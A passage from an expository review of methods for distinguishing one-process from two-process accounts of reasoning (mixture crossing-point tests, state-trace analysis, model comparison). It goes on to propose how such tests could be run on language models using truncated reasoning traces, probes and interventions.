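van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, illustrate this with two bell-shaped curves centered on 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If these numbers are natural logarithms of seconds, recall typically takes 2.7 seconds and calculation 20. The curves cross halfway between the centers, at 2, which corresponds to 7.4 seconds. The height of the combined curve depends on the share of recalled answers everywhere except at that point:

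| Share recalled | Height at 1 | Height at 2 | Height at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | .330 | .242 | .123 |
| 50% | .226 | .242 | .226 |
| 30% | .157 | .242 | .295 |

Two curves would usually cross somewhere even if one process produced both, so the test needs at least three conditions. Suppose a single process slows down from one condition to the next, giving bell-shaped curves centered on 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4, the same averages as in the three mixtures. But each pair of curves now crosses at a different point, halfway between its centers, at 1.7, 1.9 and 2.2, or 5.5, 6.7 and 9.0 seconds.

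Researchers estimate a smooth curve for each person in each condition, find where each pair of curves crosses, and test whether the crossing points differ. Van Maanen and colleagues did this with data from 20 people who switched between two tasks. One theory holds that people sometimes fail to prepare for a switch, so their response times are a mixture of prepared and unprepared responses. The data were 3.4 times as likely if the crossing points were the same in all conditions as if they differed. The test doesn't require a theory of either kind of response, but it also can't identify what the two kinds are. For example, a second distribution can come from being unprepared, which isn't a kind of reasoning.

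*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) explains how the test can also mislead. If the conditions barely differ, their curves nearly coincide, and the test will wrongly support a common crossing point. If recall and calculation take very different amounts of time, the combined curve may have two peaks with few answers in between, which makes the crossing point hard to locate. But two clear peaks are already good evidence for a mixture.

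The worst problem arises when the experiment changes one of the two distributions as well as the proportion of responses drawn from each. Harder items might make people calculate more often, but they also make each calculation take longer. The curves then cross at different points even if there are two processes.

Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) checked how well the fixed-point test works on real response times in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*. In some blocks, 44 people calculated which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, and in others they chose the one they preferred. The researchers built artificial experiments from the times in both kinds of block, so they knew whether the mixture changed between conditions. At best, the test had a 64% chance of rating a changing mixture above an unchanging one, compared with 50%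 for guessing. People also got faster during the session, and when the conditions came from different parts of it, the test did no better than guessing.

### Effects in opposite directions

Another approach is to look for two influences that affect two measures differently. A simple dissociation, in which something affects one measure but not another, is weak evidence. Consider these invented scores for people who have drilled some multiplication problems but not others:

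| Condition | Drilled problems correct | New problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drilled yesterday, no second task | 95% | 80% |
| Drilled yesterday, memory load | 94% | 55% |
| Drilled a month ago, no second task | 80% | 78% |

The memory load lowers accuracy by 25 points on new problems and by only one on drilled problems. Two processes could explain this difference, but so could one, if drilled problems are so easy that a moderate disturbance hardly affects accuracy. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that such a result is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one underlying variable.

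The last two rows are harder to explain. Accuracy on drilled problems is lower after the month-long delay than under the memory load, but accuracy on new problems is higher. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that a single process cannot produce this pattern, called a double dissociation, if both measures rise with the same underlying quantity. The fall on drilled problems would mean that this quantity had decreased, and the rise on new problems would mean that it had increased.

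State-trace analysis extends this reasoning to many conditions. Each condition becomes a point on a graph, with one measure on each axis. If one quantity determines both measures, all the points should lie on some curve that never falls. In the example, scores on new problems go from 78% to 55% to 80% as scores on drilled problems increase, so no such curve fits. With real data, researchers also have to test whether the departure from the curve is larger than chance would produce.

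The method assumes that researchers know whether a higher or lower value on each measure means more of the process. With trace length they often don't, since a long trace can come from productive work or from a failing attempt. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes a solution proposed by Dunn and Kirsner, which is to find one pair of conditions in which both measures change in the same direction and another pair, in the same experiment, in which they change in opposite directions. Reversing the direction of one measure would only swap the two patterns. The table contains both patterns, since the memory load lowers both scores compared with the first row.

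Much of the older evidence for two kinds of reasoning fails this test. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, found that much of it disappears under realistic assumptions about how the measures relate to the underlying processes. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, concluded from three experiments that a single process can explain both deduction and induction.

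In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) had students judge arguments either by their logic or by how believable the conclusion was. Some arguments had the form "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little; he has eaten too little; therefore, he is hungry." The conclusion doesn't follow, because he could have eaten too little for another reason. Training taught the students to reject such arguments when they judged logic, but it hardly changed their judgments of believability. Across 16 conditions, no single rising curve fitted the relationship between the two kinds of judgment.

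A single kind of processing can involve more than one underlying quantity. In the diffusion model, a higher boundary makes answers slower and more accurate, while a lower drift rate makes them slower and less accurate, so speed and accuracy can dissociate within one process. Ghasemi and colleagues accept that their own result might similarly reflect people assessing an argument's strength in one way but using separate thresholds for calling it valid and calling it believable.

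### Fitting one process and two

Researchers can also turn both hypotheses into mathematical models and see which fits better. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) fitted six models to data from two-response experiments, in which people answer first under time pressure and then again without it. In these models, evidence for the correct option and for the tempting one builds up separately, and the first to reach a boundary becomes the response. The simplest model uses the same parameters for the first and second responses. Others let the rate of accumulation, or how strongly the options inhibit each other, change between responses. In the rest, a parameter such as the boundary changes with the person's confidence in the first response.

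A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so the researchers compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower values are better. With 32 observations, for example, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data more than √32 ≈ 5.7 times as likely.

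The simplest model had the lowest average BIC and fitted about 70% of people best. The model in which confidence changed the boundary did better for a minority. For most people, the same process with the same settings was therefore enough to explain the difference between first and second answers. But BIC favors simple models when there are few observations per person, so a modest change in parameters could go unnoticed. The results are also preliminary, since the team was still checking whether its method recovers the right parameters from simulated data.

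Even the winning model has two competing answers from the start, which is close to what De Neys proposes. Its success is therefore evidence against separate processes for first and second answers, but not against competition between intuitions. In a later preprint, *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and De Neys report that all their models reproduced the main findings on reasoning and that the simplest captured many of them. They conclude that dual-process theories remain underdetermined unless they are specified formally.

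Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a small neural network with two pathways to predict how often people choose each of nine possible responses to 64 syllogisms. The pathway labeled intuition had 165 adjustable parameters. The one labeled deliberation had 470 and could combine five internal states. On syllogisms left out of training, the intuition pathway's predictions correlated .73 with people's answers and the deliberation pathway's correlated .82, a reliable difference.

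The experiment does not test whether the two pathways process information in the ways their labels suggest. Both learned from the same human answers, with no information about which ones people had given quickly. The deliberation pathway was also almost three times as large as the other, so it might have done better because of its size. An ordinary network with a single pathway reached .71, and its difference from the deliberation pathway could be due to chance. A more direct test would train one pathway on people's first answers and another of equal size on their second answers, then check whether a single network predicts both equally well.

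### What a tempting answer hides

Most experiments on fast and slow reasoning use lure items. Feiman argues in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence* that these items reveal little about how the overridden process works by itself. He compares using them to studying walking by tying weights to people's ankles. The researcher concludes that people are bad at walking if they fall, or that walking takes effort if they finish the lap, but in both cases the experiment has measured the effect of the weights.

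Feiman's historical example is Jean Piaget's work on children's understanding of number. Piaget showed children two identical rows of coins, and they correctly said that the rows had the same number. When he spread one row out, children as old as six said that the numbers differed. He concluded that they could not reason about number separately from length. Later researchers used tasks without the misleading length cue and found that much younger children understand a good deal about number. To show this, the researchers did not need to fully explain why Piaget's task is so hard.

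Lure items are still useful for studying interference, the main subject of De Neys's theory of conflict and uncertainty. But a wrong answer to one doesn't show that a person or model lacks the relevant ability. Removing the lure takes some care, because the tempting shortcut gives the right answer in the usual control items. For the bat-and-ball problem, a tester could say that the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, then ask for the total. This version gives no total to subtract from, but someone who reads "a dollar more" as "a dollar" will still answer $1.05 instead of $1.10.

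### What a test of language models needs

The same methods could work on language models, with tokens in place of seconds. Separate runs of the same model do not affect each other, so the practice effects that spoiled the crossing-point test in Couto and colleagues' data would not arise.

Researchers need many runs of each problem to use this advantage. With 100 or more runs, they can compare a model's successes and failures on the same problem, which was not possible with Wang's data on the ARC puzzles.

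Researchers need to compare fluent and labored answers at similar levels of accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get about 40% right, but half of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. On an easier set where it gets 95% right, lucky guesses will make up less than 2% of the correct answers. Comparing correct answers from the two sets may therefore only show the difference between guessing and knowing.

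New problems prevent test-takers from recalling a solution instead of reasoning, but researchers need to know in advance how hard the problems are. A program that generates problems can vary the number of steps independently of whether there is a tempting wrong answer. Otherwise, problems with a tempting wrong answer might take longer only because they have more steps.

It is hard to impose a deadline on a language model by instruction. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, told Qwen3-14B to be concise and to stay within a token limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384. As the limit rose, the median trace on GPQA questions grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens, and 1.9% of traces complied with the tightest limit. A probe could read the limit from the activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly not after the reasoning had begun. Researchers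 who rely on such an instruction could wrongly conclude that time pressure has no effect. To impose a real deadline, they have to cut the trace off themselves.

Carlon and colleagues compared runs of the same length. If GPT-OSS-20B finished reasoning on a question after 400 tokens at low effort, for example, they would cut off a high-effort run on the same question at 400 tokens and take an answer from each. Across two models, two benchmarks and two lower effort settings, the finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the interrupted ones.

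Most of the advantage of lower effort seems to come from stopping sooner rather than from more efficient reasoning. When the researchers cut every run at 512 tokens, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the difference in accuracy. Pairs in which both runs were still going contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the differences within those pairs was reliable. Anyone who compares runs without checking whether they have finished can therefore mistake an earlier stop for a different way of reasoning.

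An instruction can also change the reasoning itself. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the gain was still 2.7 points. At 2,048 tokens, the corresponding difference was 0.5 points and could have been due to chance.

An analysis of only the unfinished runs covers a less typical sample as the runs get longer. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA were still going, presumably on the questions that were hardest for the model. Researchers should therefore report how many runs remain at each length, along with results for all runs.

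Confidence also depends on whether a run has finished. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, but in at most 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. High confidence may mean only that the run has finished, not that the model reached the answer easily or that the answer is right.

Researchers who use a probe to find when an answer settles need a second probe for the next candidate the model will output. They need both because a probe can detect the coming word even when there is no sign of a decision, as the emission gap that Han and colleagues measured shows.

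Finally, researchers have to intervene, because a trace or an activation can accompany an answer without affecting it. Carlon and colleagues replaced the traces of two models with traces of the same length from other questions. Accuracy fell by about 18 points, which shows that, on average, the models used the content of their traces. To find out whether a particular answer depends on a particular step, researchers can change that step and let the model continue. If they change activations instead, they should not edit those at the final answer.

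### Manipulations without a counterpart

Cutting off the trace is a reasonable substitute for a deadline, but nothing corresponds as clearly to a memory load. A tester could ask a model to remember a pattern of dots while it solves a problem. But the pattern would stay in the text, where the model can look it up at any time, so it need not occupy whatever the model uses to solve the problem. Suppressing part of the activations, as Anthropic did with the concepts that its Jacobian lens found, may come closer. But this damages the network, while a person under load has an intact brain that is busy with something else.

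Gaze has no good counterpart in a language model either. A person looks at one part of a puzzle at a time, but a model processes all the words of a question together. Its attention weights control how much information passes from one token to another, but every layer uses many sets of them at once, so they don't form a single sequence like a person's eye movements. A reasoning trace may mention the parts of a puzzle in order, but that is closer to thinking aloud than to a recording of eye movements.

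Access is a more practical obstacle. Researchers need the trace to cut or change it, and they need the activations to use probes. Developers of commercial models often show only a summary of the trace and keep the network private. A summary can't replace the original, because its length and wording depend on how the developer produces it. Most outside researchers therefore work with open-weight models, whose connection strengths anyone can download, and the findings may not hold for other models. Developers can run these tests on their own systems, as Anthropic has done with Claude.

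### A complete design

An experiment that meets all these conditions could follow the arithmetic drill that Grabner and De Smedt gave their students. A program would generate several hundred problems, each with eight steps and a two-digit answer. One might begin "start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 4". The researchers would check that an open-weight reasoning model solves nearly all of them with a reasoning trace and almost none without one.

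They would then train four copies of the model on the questions and final answers, without any steps. Each problem would appear 0, 5, 20 or 80 times in a copy's training data. These counts would rotate across the copies, so that a problem new to one copy would be drilled 80 times in another. Differences between drilled and new problems could then not come from the problems themselves, and every copy would get the same total amount of training.

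Each copy would attempt every problem 200 times. The researchers would keep the problems that all four copies get right at least 95% of the time with a full trace. They would force answers at fixed lengths, starting before the first token of the trace, and record which runs had already finished. The settling point of a run is the first length from which every forced answer matches the final one. Continuing some runs many times from that point would show whether the answer had settled.

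Suppose new problems settle after about 300 tokens, and problems drilled 20 times settle after an average of 150. If drilling gradually reduces the work a problem needs, most runs on the drilled problems should settle around 150 tokens. If it instead replaces calculation with recall, half the runs might settle at once and half might still take about 300 tokens. Both patterns have the same average, so telling them apart requires looking at the distribution. If the two groups overlap too much to see, researchers can look for them with the crossing-point test.

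The researchers would intervene in two ways. First, they would change one intermediate result in the trace before the answer appears and see whether the final answer changes to match. Second, they would suppress small groups of units in the network and measure accuracy both on thoroughly drilled problems answered without a trace and on new problems answered with one. They would choose the groups using half of the problems and test them on the other half. Since some units may be needed just to write a long text, they would also check that the model can still copy out a finished trace.

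The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Measurement | One process in varying amounts | Two kinds of processing |
|---|---|---|
| Settling points as drilling increases | All runs gradually settle earlier, so the crossing points move | Runs move from a late group to an early one, and the curves cross at one point |
| Changed step in the trace | Matters gradually less as drilling increases | Hardly matters in early-settling runs, and matters as much in late-settling runs as on new problems |
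| Suppressed units | Suppression that hurts new problems more also hurts drilled ones at least as much | Some groups hurt drilled problems more, while others hurt new problems more |

Some results would be harder to interpret. Drilling might also shorten any calculation the model still has to do, which would move the crossing points even if there are two kinds of processing. The late group would still be visible if it stayed well apart from the early one. A model that has recalled the answer might still follow a changed step instead, which would make the answer look labored.

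The measurements could also conflict. If the runs formed two groups but suppression always hurt both kinds of problem in the same order, the model might be using the same units to recall an answer and to work one out. If suppression had opposite effects but settling points shifted gradually, separate parts of the network might both contribute to every answer, in proportions that change with practice. To distinguish recall from a faster general method, the researchers could change one number in a drilled problem. A model that had only memorized the answer would either repeat the old answer or again take about 300 tokens to settle on one.
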